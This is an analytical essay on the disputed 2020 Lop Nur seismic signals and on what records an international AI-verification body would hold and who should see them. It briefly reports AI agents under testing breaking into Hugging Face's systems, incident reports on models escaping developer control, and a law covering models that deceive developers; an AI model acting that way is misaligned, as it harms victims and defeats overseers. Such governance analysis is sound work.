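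Both superpowers tried this during the Cold War. In the Sterling test, the United States exploded a small device in a salt dome in Mississippi, and the Soviet Union used a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could hide a test of roughly 1,000 tons. That is about 33 cubic metres of cavity per ton, close to the ratio in De Geer's estimate for North Korea.

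The Norwegian formula that seismologists used in the North Korean dispute gives a first estimate of 10 tons of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75, assuming that the explosive was in tight contact with the rock. SWP attributes the same figure to the State Department. Osugi reports a range of 3 to 15 tons from NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors nuclear tests. If the bomb was in a cavity, analysts have to multiply the formula's estimate by an unknown muffling factor.

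| Where the explosion took place | Muffling factor | Source of the factor | Yield for magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In tight contact with rock | 1 | – | 10 tons |
| In a long cavity like a tunnel | 5–10 | Kitov, from chemical explosions | 50–100 tons |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | US National Academies, in Liang | 200–400 tons |
| In a salt cavity, best result on record | 70 | US National Academies, in Liang | 700 tons |

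By the same formula, an unmuffled 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.0, and its ground motion would be almost 20 times as large as the signal at Makanchi. Kitov estimates that the IDC's reviewed bulletin for this part of Asia is complete only above magnitude 4.0. A test of several hundred tons in a cavity that muffled it well could therefore go unidentified, as could a quarry blast or a minor earthquake.

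The geology of Lop Nur affects how much a test there could be muffled. Rodgers and Bermudez argue in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. If the alleged test took place in the tunnels that China used before, where Rodgers and Bermudez looked for traces of it, the lower decoupling factors for rock apply.

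Hard rock also cracks, and Kitov expects vaporised material from a test in such rock to escape and reveal the test. Osugi points out that nobody has announced detecting radioactive gas from June 2020. This counts somewhat against a test, though a well-sealed cavity might release too little gas for a distant station to detect.

SWP argues that the event was nuclear because multiplying 10 tons by the muffling factor of 20 to 40 gives a yield of 200 to 400 tons, which would be too large for the chemical explosions that weapons laboratories use in permitted experiments. But the muffling factor applies only if the explosion was muffled, which is part of what the United States has to prove. Without that assumption, the signal fits 10 tons of ordinary explosive, or no explosion at all.

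### What NORSAR could conclude from one station

NORSAR runs Norway's National Data Centre, so it has access to the network's recordings. On 19 February it announced that it had found a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nur. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation (Liang quotes the announcement).

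Data from a single station can be misleading because earthquakes send out strong P waves in some directions and strong S waves in others. A station in a direction with strong P waves and weak S waves will record something that resembles an explosion. With stations on several sides, analysts can check whether the pattern holds in every direction. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the weak signal was another reason for caution.

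Dando's yield figures were somewhat higher than those Osugi reports. Dando said the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons without muffling, and to hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. This range shows how little one can infer about the size of a hidden test from its magnitude.

SWP is much surer than NORSAR. It describes two explosions directly beneath the test site and says that national stations also recorded them, without naming any. It interprets the second signal, 12 seconds after the first, as the collapse of the cavity, which can follow an underground test. But a collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion, and the CTBTO's two locations are 60 kilometres apart. The locations are too uncertain for this to rule out a collapse, but they don't support one either. An earthquake and its aftershock would also produce two signals from one place, and Yeaw himself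 spoke of one explosion.

Earthquakes do occur near Lop Nur. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site and found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's nuclear tests. Its ground motion was about 100 times stronger than that of the disputed event, so analysts could compare recordings from stations at various distances.

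### Kitov's search of three days of recordings

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist who has published on this method with Lassina Zerbo, instead looked for weak events that the IDC's routine processing had missed. In March 2026 he reported on the recordings of 21 to 23 June 2020 from a region of north-western China somewhat larger than France. He covered three days because he knew the date only from the news and could not tell which time zone it referred to. He did not use the 09:18 time that Yeaw and Floyd had given in February.

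The IDC's standard detector compares a recording's average strength over the last few moments with its average over a longer period, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a threshold. It does not use the shape of the waves. Kitov instead used waveform cross-correlation, the template matching that Schaff and colleagues had applied to the North Korean recordings.

Kitov used 76 known events from the IDC's bulletin as templates. His program searched the recordings of all available IMS stations for matches, at a threshold that allowed about one detection a minute at each station. It then checked whether matches at different stations could have come from one source near the template event, requiring arrival times within two seconds of the prediction. It gave more weight to stations that had often recorded earlier events in the same area.

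The program found 30 events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The IDC's reviewed bulletin lists only one for that region and period, the event at 10:38. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 universal time. Kitov attributes most of the 30 to open-pit mining and other industry because of these hours and because the events cluster in places with a history of activity. The disputed signal at 09:18 falls within the same hours, when the program found about one event every 80 minutes across the region, so its timing is unremarkable, but the timing doesn't show where the signal came from.

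The study does not settle the allegation. Kitov doesn't list the time of each event, so a reader can't tell whether the disputed signal is among the 12. It may well not be, because the program favours events that several stations recorded, and NORSAR could find the signal at only one. All 76 templates were events from 2003 or later, after China's last declared test, so none was a nuclear explosion, and a test too far from all of them would not have matched any. No analyst had reviewed the 30 events, and the program placed the 10:38 event far from the location given in the bulletin.

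A better search would use recordings of China's own tests as templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought templates from a known test site might let the network detect underground explosions of a few tons or less. The method needs either stations that were already recording when China last tested in 1996 or a good way to adapt old recordings to newer instruments.

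### Which records the analysts had

Outsiders began their checks at a disadvantage. Jeffrey Lewis looked at public seismic data for 22 June 2020 and found no sign of an explosion near the site, NPR reported on 11 February. He had only the date, so he had to search the whole day. Rodgers and Bermudez searched several public databases and found no event at Lop Nur, only the one at 10:38, some 200 kilometres away. They quote Floyd's first statement but not his second. These databases list events that an agency has already found, so a missing entry is weak evidence against an event of magnitude 2.75.

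| Analyst | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | PS23, perhaps with secret intelligence | Almost certainly an explosion |
| CTBTO | IMS recordings | Two very small events, cause unknown |
| NORSAR | One seismic station in Kazakhstan | Looks like an explosion, but an earthquake is possible |
| Kitov | IMS recordings for three days | 30 weak events, none identified as a test |
| Lewis | Public seismic data | No sign of an explosion |
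| Rodgers and Bermudez | Public databases and satellite images | Inconclusive |

The satellite images showed the tunnels in the north of the test site on 26 March 2020 and on 25 June, three days after the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between the two dates. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in those tunnels without leaving anything visible in satellite images.

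Authorized users can get the PS23 recordings from Vienna. Other scientists might get them through vDEC, unless the rule on "specific verification cases" prevents it. The CTBTO did not publish the recordings with either statement. It is unclear whether the public can download them from another archive, as it can the recordings from Ala-Archa in Kyrgyzstan. Kitov used IMS recordings but doesn't explain how he obtained them, so a reader who wants to repeat his work has no obvious way to get the same files.

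Even some governments may not have known about the signals. Kitov's account of the IDC's reviewed bulletin implies that it listed no event at 09:18. A state that relied on the bulletin, as those without experienced seismologists do, would have learned of the two events from Floyd's press statement, when everyone else did.

### China's reply and the months that followed

China denied the claims from the start. Its foreign ministry called them "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, cited Floyd's first statement in China's defence. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published his remarks, and China Daily (2026) reported that he saw the statement as fully disproving the accusation. The statement did not rule out a test, because it covered only events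 that looked like tests, and the network can't identify a well-muffled test of a few hundred tons.

After Yeaw's speech and Floyd's second statement, the Chinese embassy in Washington again called the allegation unfounded and accused the United States of "political manipulation", but it did not offer another explanation for the signals. China could have published recordings from its own national stations, some of which are probably much closer to Lop Nur than Makanchi is. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish research institute, notes that the State Department's 2020 report mentioned China blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

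On 9 March, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years, according to United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. Officials said China had designed the tests to produce weak seismic signals. In New York on 29 April, Floyd was more open about the network's limits than he had been in February, and said his organization was "way less confident" below 500 tons, according to Rudaw.

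*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 30 September the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test. Analysts can use such an experiment to learn what a muffled explosion of known size looks like, much as they learned from the charge that the Argentine navy set off during its search for the San Juan. American rock may muffle an explosion differently from the rock at Lop Nur, so any comparison with the alleged Chinese test will be rough.

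In August, SWP made the clearest call for more data. It wanted China to accept on-site inspections, more comprehensive sharing of data from monitoring stations and advance notice of civilian underground explosions. It did not say whether the public should also see the data. It added that the United States could clear up much of the uncertainty by releasing more of its evidence, but acknowledged that Washington had reasons to protect its intelligence sources.

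### What the recordings could settle

Publishing a few minutes of recordings from PS23 would let seismologists outside governments test Yeaw's claim that the signal was "entirely not consistent" with an earthquake. They could measure the P and S waves and compare them with those of known earthquakes and blasts at the same station, as Kim and colleagues did at Mudanjiang. They could also check whether the two signals came from the same direction and distance. If so, a cavity collapse or an aftershock would be plausible. If not, the signals had separate sources and SWP's explanation fails.

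With years of recordings from PS23, they could use the 09:18 signal as a template and search the archive for similar ones. A quarry blasts repeatedly in roughly the same place, so dozens of close matches on working days would point strongly to mining. If there were no matches, mining would be less likely, but the signal could still have come from an isolated earthquake or a single secret test.

Wider access would achieve only so much, because authorized users in about 150 states already have access to the recordings. The American and Chinese governments are both entitled to them and still contradict each other. Open recordings did not settle the dispute over the similarly weak North Korean event either. The main effect of wider access would be that more people could publicly correct an overconfident minister or research institute. At present the public must rely mostly on NORSAR, the CTBTO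 and the accuser.

Only radionuclide readings could show that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO could publish the xenon measurements that its stations downwind of Lop Nur took in the weeks after 22 June 2020, but neither of its statements mentions them. An unusual mixture of xenon isotopes would be strong evidence for the US allegation, but ordinary readings would not settle the question.

An on-site inspection could provide more evidence. Osugi notes that if the treaty were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification, directly or through the CTBTO, and then request an inspection. Inspectors could sample gas from the soil and look for a cavity. Any xenon from 2020 has decayed, so they would now depend on longer-lived traces and on the cavity or its rubble. They would also have to choose where to look, because an inspection area can be at most 50 kilometres across, which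 is too small to cover both of the CTBTO's locations.

Osugi also suggests that China could have prevented the suspicion by giving advance notice of large chemical explosions, as the treaty encourages. But that provision covers explosions of 300 tons or more, which is thirty times the estimated size of this event if it was an unmuffled explosion.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, and the United States and China are both among the nine states that still have to ratify it. They could still agree to visits before then. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

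## What an AI monitoring body would hold and who would want it secret

The CTBTO's members have argued since the 1990s over who may see its recordings of seismic activity, ocean sound and traces of gas. No international body monitors AI development yet, but researchers have published plans for checking whether states comply with an agreement on AI. We can infer from these plans which records such a body would hold, and most of them would reveal much more than a seismic trace does.

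Three reports discuss the question in detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is about how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers similar ground in more technical detail, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the politics. Baker and colleagues leave open who should do the checking, and Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but the records would be much the same whoever collected them.

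### Records that developers would have to supply

Most international agreements rely on figures that states report about themselves, which inspectors or auditors then check. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on the international control of solar geoengineering, points out that the test ban is unusual because its stations measure the forbidden event directly.

A monitoring body for AI could measure very little this way. A data centre that trains a large model needs a lot of power, cooling and land, so satellites and electricity records can show that it exists. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to reveal the broad shape of a state's investments but not what its computers are calculating.

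Baker and colleagues therefore start from declarations, in which owners and users of large amounts of computing power would report what they have and what they do with it. They define a large amount as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. The checkers would then have to establish that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody was hiding a data centre.

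Confidentiality would matter more for an AI monitoring body than it does for the test ban. Seismic waves from North Korea's tests reached stations in other countries whether or not its government agreed. An AI developer would have to hand over its records or let somebody install instruments in its building. A developer that feared a leak could resist, and the body would get no record. The nearest parallel in the test ban is the radioactivity data from the Russian stations that stopped transmitting in 2019, which few instruments elsewhere could replace.

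### Where the chips are

The simplest record would be a register of AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run models. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep it accurate. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Or a chip could prove its rough position by answering messages from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then answer in its place.

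*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds customs and energy use data, which could help find undeclared chips. Suppliers and their customers may want the customs data kept secret because it could also reveal who buys from whom.

Armed forces would have the strongest reason to object to a register. Harack and colleagues expect that a military that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all its chips are, because the rival could bomb or hack the sites. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent supports sharing locations between rivals more than it supports making them public.

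Checking a chip's position need not reveal its address. Timing its replies may show only the general area, and Harack and colleagues suggest putting monitored chips in movable containers whose position stays hidden. Unlike a seismic bulletin, which gives the locations of past events, a chip register would show where valuable equipment is now.

### What the chips are doing

To check a limit on training, the body would need to know what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre keep a registry of its chips' activities and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

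Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over a 90-day review period, they can work for at most 21.6 million chip-hours. If checkers confirm declared work that used 20 million, the other 1.6 million remain unexplained, enough to keep about 740 chips busy for the whole period. The checkers then have to decide whether a forbidden run could fit into that remainder. A run could also be split across small remainders at several data centres, so the body might have to monitor fairly small sites as well.

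Even from the registry alone, a competitor could learn when a company started to train its next model and roughly how big the run was. But a company could enter false figures, so checkers would want to repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They would need the inputs to do this, and Baker and colleagues list model weights, training code, training data and records of how people used the model. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

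A leak of a model's weights would be more dangerous than a leak of any record in the test ban's archive. An analyst can estimate a bomb's strength from a seismic recording, but nobody can build the bomb from it. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, including any dangerous abilities.

A data centre may also serve many customers. As War on the Rocks points out, the same cluster of chips may be used for permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A full record of its activity could therefore expose information about a hospital's patients or an intelligence agency's interests. Both the company that runs the data centre and its customers, who may never have agreed to any monitoring, would want that record kept secret.

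Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit the storage of customer data. Small customers could be exempt, large ones could keep their own logs and produce them on request, and companies could delete data after a few days if nothing looked wrong. Companies could also store data only in the customer's own country or keep just a random sample. Storing the data for a month would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it.

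A record of a data centre's electricity use would be much closer to a seismic trace, because it tracks a single quantity over time and contains no code or customer data. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements could distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work if a government was trying to deceive the checkers. They are more hopeful about limiting the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

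### Test results and the tests themselves

An agreement might also require developers to test their models, for instance to find out whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon. A detailed test report could show criminals which models to use and which safeguards fail. It could also hurt the developer's sales and show rival governments how advanced its models are.

The examiners would also want some secrecy, because developers who know the test questions in advance can train a model to pass, and a test about weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep some of their test material secret.

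Baker and colleagues propose protecting both sides with confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips. The developer supplies its model and the examiner supplies its questions, both encrypted. Only one program, running on specific hardware, can read them, and both sides can inspect that program beforehand. The hardware runs the test and attaches a digital signature to the result.

If the program releases only "pass" or "fail", almost nothing can leak. That answer is one bit, while a model whose weights fill a terabyte contains 8 trillion bits. The examiner can learn more from a few thousand characters of explanation, but that may be enough to reveal a training method or some of a user's data.

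This protection is not yet reliable. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers can break current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a well-resourced state. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used the technology in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic, which shows that it can work when the parties cooperate.

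Governments also couldn't check a pass or fail result the way a seismologist checks a bulletin against the recordings. In a confidential test, no government would see the raw data, so each would have to trust the program and the hardware.

To make that trust easier, Harack and colleagues propose that rivals jointly build a data centre in a neutral country, inspect all its equipment and monitor it. Either side might have the right to wipe the data centre's memory if it feared theft. The researchers concede that nobody has publicly solved the security problems of such a building. If automatic tests left serious doubt, human assessors could look at the secret material and then live apart from society for a time, so they could not pass on what they had seen.

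### Inspections, witnesses and incident reports

Inspectors would learn things that no agreement required them to look for. An inspector who counts chips also sees how a company cools and connects them and how well it guards the building. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes from a comparison of earlier security agreements that checks on AI may need access to code as well as to data centres.

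Fear of this kind has damaged other agreements. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry, worried about its trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this episode and recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Harack and colleagues mention Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime.

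The test ban is a closer comparison for AI inspections than for training records, because its confidentiality clauses also cover what inspectors happen to see. Nobody has yet used those clauses in a real inspection.

The body might also interview employees and receive reports from whistleblowers. Unlike seismometers, these witnesses can be punished for what they reveal, so they may need secrecy more than anyone else. An employee who reports a government's secret project risks prison or worse, and removing the employee's name may not be enough protection if only five people knew the fact.

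Incident reports would describe accidents, thefts and cases in which a model escaped its developer's control. They may explain exactly how an attacker or a model got past a defence, which other attackers could exploit until every affected company had fixed the fault. Earthquake records carry no such risk. The danger usually shrinks once the fault is fixed, whereas stolen weights remain useful for as long as the model does. After the fix, a company's main reason for secrecy may be embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit.

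Some findings would be ambiguous, like the two weak signals from western China in 2020. Baker and colleagues suggest that checkers first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the chips be switched off. Even a request for clarification could be damaging if it became public, because readers might see it as an accusation.

### How the proposals would protect secrets

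Most of the proposals try to keep secrets from the monitoring body. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the United Nations' scientific advisers describe the goal as letting one party confirm how another developed and tested its AI without compromising the system's security or proprietary information. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a stricter condition, that confidential data must not leave the monitored building even in encrypted form. Only information that both sides have agreed on in advance may come out. More recently, Harack (2026) also holds in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

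*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would by contrast set up a technical body to collect declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers, and pass all of them unfiltered to the United States and China. Each country would then judge compliance for itself, with help from its own intelligence agencies. Staff who leaked information would face criminal penalties.

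This is closer to the CTBTO's practice of giving governments raw data and letting them judge it. It would also depend less on unproven technology. But the other members would have to let the two strongest AI powers see everything they hand over, including material that American and Chinese companies might find commercially useful. Penalties for staff in the technical body would not prevent that. At the CTBTO, every signatory gets the same recordings, so a small state that shares its data with the great powers also gets theirs.

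The test ban plays only a small part in this literature. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the CTBTO's monitoring network as a precedent for cooperation on verification. The draft treaty on superintelligence also refers to the test ban, but it cites Article IV for states' right to use their own satellites and sensors. Researchers more often start from the IAEA. Baker and colleagues adapted their list of things to check from the IAEA's method of testing whether declarations are correct and complete. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the agency's tools one by one.

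The IAEA is the better model for collecting the records, since it too checks what states declare. The CTBTO is more useful for deciding who may see the evidence once a body has it. Whether its open sharing among governments would suit AI depends on the record. Harack and colleagues, in a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observe that a scheme may be reasonable for road traffic patterns and impractical for state secrets. A register of large data centres is closer to traffic patterns, while model weights clearly belong with state secrets.

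### What companies must disclose now

Governments already collect some of these records. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The table compares their rules on who gets which information.

| Subject | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
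| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Protection of secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and security interests | Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law |
| Sharing with other authorities | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
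| What the public gets | A summary of each model's training data and a list of the most capable models | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with deletions; a yearly anonymous summary of incidents from 2027 |

The European rules resemble the test ban's confidentiality clauses. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. That limits the damage from a leak, but it means nobody could go back to an old file years later, as seismologists did with recordings from 2010. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, will start in December 2027 and August 2028, after an amendment that the National Law Review describes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

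SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A company that deletes something from a published document to protect a trade secret or public safety must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. Readers can therefore at least see that something is missing. The company must also keep the full version for five years.

The law defines incidents narrowly. Three of its four categories involve actual harm to people or property, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that causes no such harm may therefore not have to be reported.

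The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, relies on the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor normally reports to the company that hired it, so what outsiders learn will depend on what the company or the government publishes. On 4 October Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

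Four days before the accord, after Trump's summit with China's leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, with the next exchange planned by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A government that used the channel would be admitting a weakness to its main rival, so it would have a strong reason to say little. It might still report a serious accident if silence could make the rival suspect an attack. Other governments will have to rely on what Washington and Beijing choose to tell them.

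### How long two incidents took to come out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, which it had been testing for hacking skills. On 26 August OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

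The victim could report the break-in first because it had its own evidence. Sweden was in a similar position in 2020, when radioactive particles from elsewhere reached its filters. But OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done and why, so a full explanation depended on its cooperation. The delay between the first notice and the detailed account is not unusual for a technical investigation. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied from 20 July, the state would have had a first report by 4 August, three weeks before the public got the full reports.

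The other incident, access to Australia's Medicare portal, happened in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Medicare is the country's public health insurance system, so the government most needed to know. An international body could have shortened the delay only if someone who knew of the access had been obliged to report it and the body had been free to pass the report on to Australia.

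## Access rules an AI monitoring body could adopt

The members of an AI monitoring body would have to agree on who may see its records before anyone supplied them, because a company can't make information secret again once others have read it. Scholars have argued for decades about how much international organisations should publish, but only part of that debate appears in the literature on AI.

### The case for openness

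Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes the dominant view among scholars of international organisations. In this view, an organisation collects information on who keeps the rules and releases it widely. This damages cheats' reputations and helps citizens and campaigners put pressure on their governments.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public sources to detect AI systems that escape human control, makes a similar argument about AI. It argues that monitoring by intelligence services alone would rule out democratic accountability, and that many independent participants could notice signs that no central institution could collect. But it also says that open sources can't replace intelligence methods such as monitoring communications between AI agents.

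Legitimacy matters most to countries without strong intelligence services. If only the United States and China saw the evidence, Kenya's government would have to take their word that a violation had occurred. Baker and colleagues warn that checks on AI could concentrate information and power without restraints. Sharing records with every member government would solve much of this problem, so legitimacy is a stronger reason to give states equal access than to publish the records.

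Judging from the test ban, openness would also let outsiders check accusations. In the Lop Nur dispute, NORSAR could correct an overconfident claim because it had the recordings. If Washington accused Beijing of a forbidden training run, experts elsewhere could check the claim only if they could see the records of what the chips had done.

They would also need to know what a training run normally looks like. Seismologists have decades of recordings from known explosions, while public records of large training runs are scarce. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists a dataset from the Shanghai AI Lab that covers 880,000 computing jobs over six months in 2023, including language model training. Another, from Alibaba, covers 6,500 chips over two months. Engineers use such data to run data centres more efficiently, and a monitoring body could use them to improve its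 methods. The two datasets also show that developers sometimes release usage records.

Early warning is a weaker reason to publish records, because people who need a warning want to know what the danger is and what to do about it. Tsunami centres issue such warnings without releasing their recordings, and an AI monitoring body could warn of an attack while keeping the underlying logs closed.

### The case for secrecy

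Carnegie and Carson argue that some secrecy makes international bodies more effective. They start from what they call a disclosure dilemma, in which a state or company has evidence that somebody broke the rules and wants others to act on it, but publishing the evidence would help its enemies or competitors. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, the pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who could then destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. Removing the sensitive details doesn't solve the problem, because readers have less reason to believe what is left.

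An organisation can make sharing evidence less risky by promising to keep the details secret, check the evidence itself and publish only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted such procedures, and the United States then supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson found that almost half of international organisations have some confidentiality process.

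The same could apply to AI. A cloud company that noticed a customer had hidden a large training run might report it to a discreet body but not to a newspaper, because a public report would make its other customers wonder what the company might reveal about them.

But Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that when evidence is kept secret, states can influence whom the body investigates by supplying evidence about their rivals and withholding evidence about their friends. Outsiders can't tell what has been left out, because they can't see the evidence.

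*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the privacy of cloud customers as another reason for secrecy. Collecting less data may protect them best, and a monitoring body needs no access rules for information it never collects. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips or racks only to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

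The argument that secrecy encourages participation depends on whether anyone can refuse to take part. The European Union is a test case because reporting there is mandatory. Since 2024, data centres with a computing load of at least 500 kilowatts have had to report their energy use, water use and other figures to an EU database, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. Only totals for each member state are public, The Journal in Ireland reported.

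Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the secrecy clause to requests from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The clause blocks disclosure even when somebody asks under the EU's law on access to documents, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*. The European Commission denied copying the industry's wording, according to The News International's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause, which they called unlawful (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

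Operators had a legal duty to supply these figures, so the EU did not need to promise secrecy to get them. An international body would be in a weaker position, because states can refuse to join an agreement or leave it. But the companies asked for secrecy even over electricity and water use, which reveals far less than code or model weights. A monitoring body should therefore expect its members to ask for more secrecy than they need. It could require them to justify secrecy for each type of record instead of accepting one clause that covers everything.

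Secrecy might also prevent false accusations. This too is an inference from the test ban, where governments wanted time to weigh the evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from public sources, once calculated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin had a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. In a tense dispute, such an error could have led to a claim that somebody was hiding a huge number of chips.

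The analysts made this mistake because they had too little information, and official figures would have corrected it. The risk of false accusations is therefore a poor reason to withhold facts that would clear an innocent state.

### A 30-day training run in numbers

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, or AI chips, and uses them all to train one model for 30 days. The amount of computing is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run in seconds:

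100,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The example assumes that each chip runs at about half its peak speed, because chips in a real run lose time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 chips of this type draw about 10 megawatts. The example site would therefore draw about 100 megawatts and use about 72 gigawatt-hours over the month.

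If the monitoring body published the total of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, readers could compare it with a limit in the agreement, and competitors would learn roughly how ambitious the project was. But the total wouldn't show when the run took place, how many chips it used or how long it lasted, since 200,000 chips running for 15 days would produce the same total as 50,000 chips running for 60 days.

An hourly trace of the same run has 720 values. A competitor could see the day the run began and ended, how often it stopped because of faults, and how fast the engineers restarted it. Smaller bursts of computing beforehand would suggest experiments. If the trace continued after the run, a daily rise and fall might show when the chips had started serving users, and so when the company had launched its new model. After following a few runs and launches, the competitor could predict the next launch.

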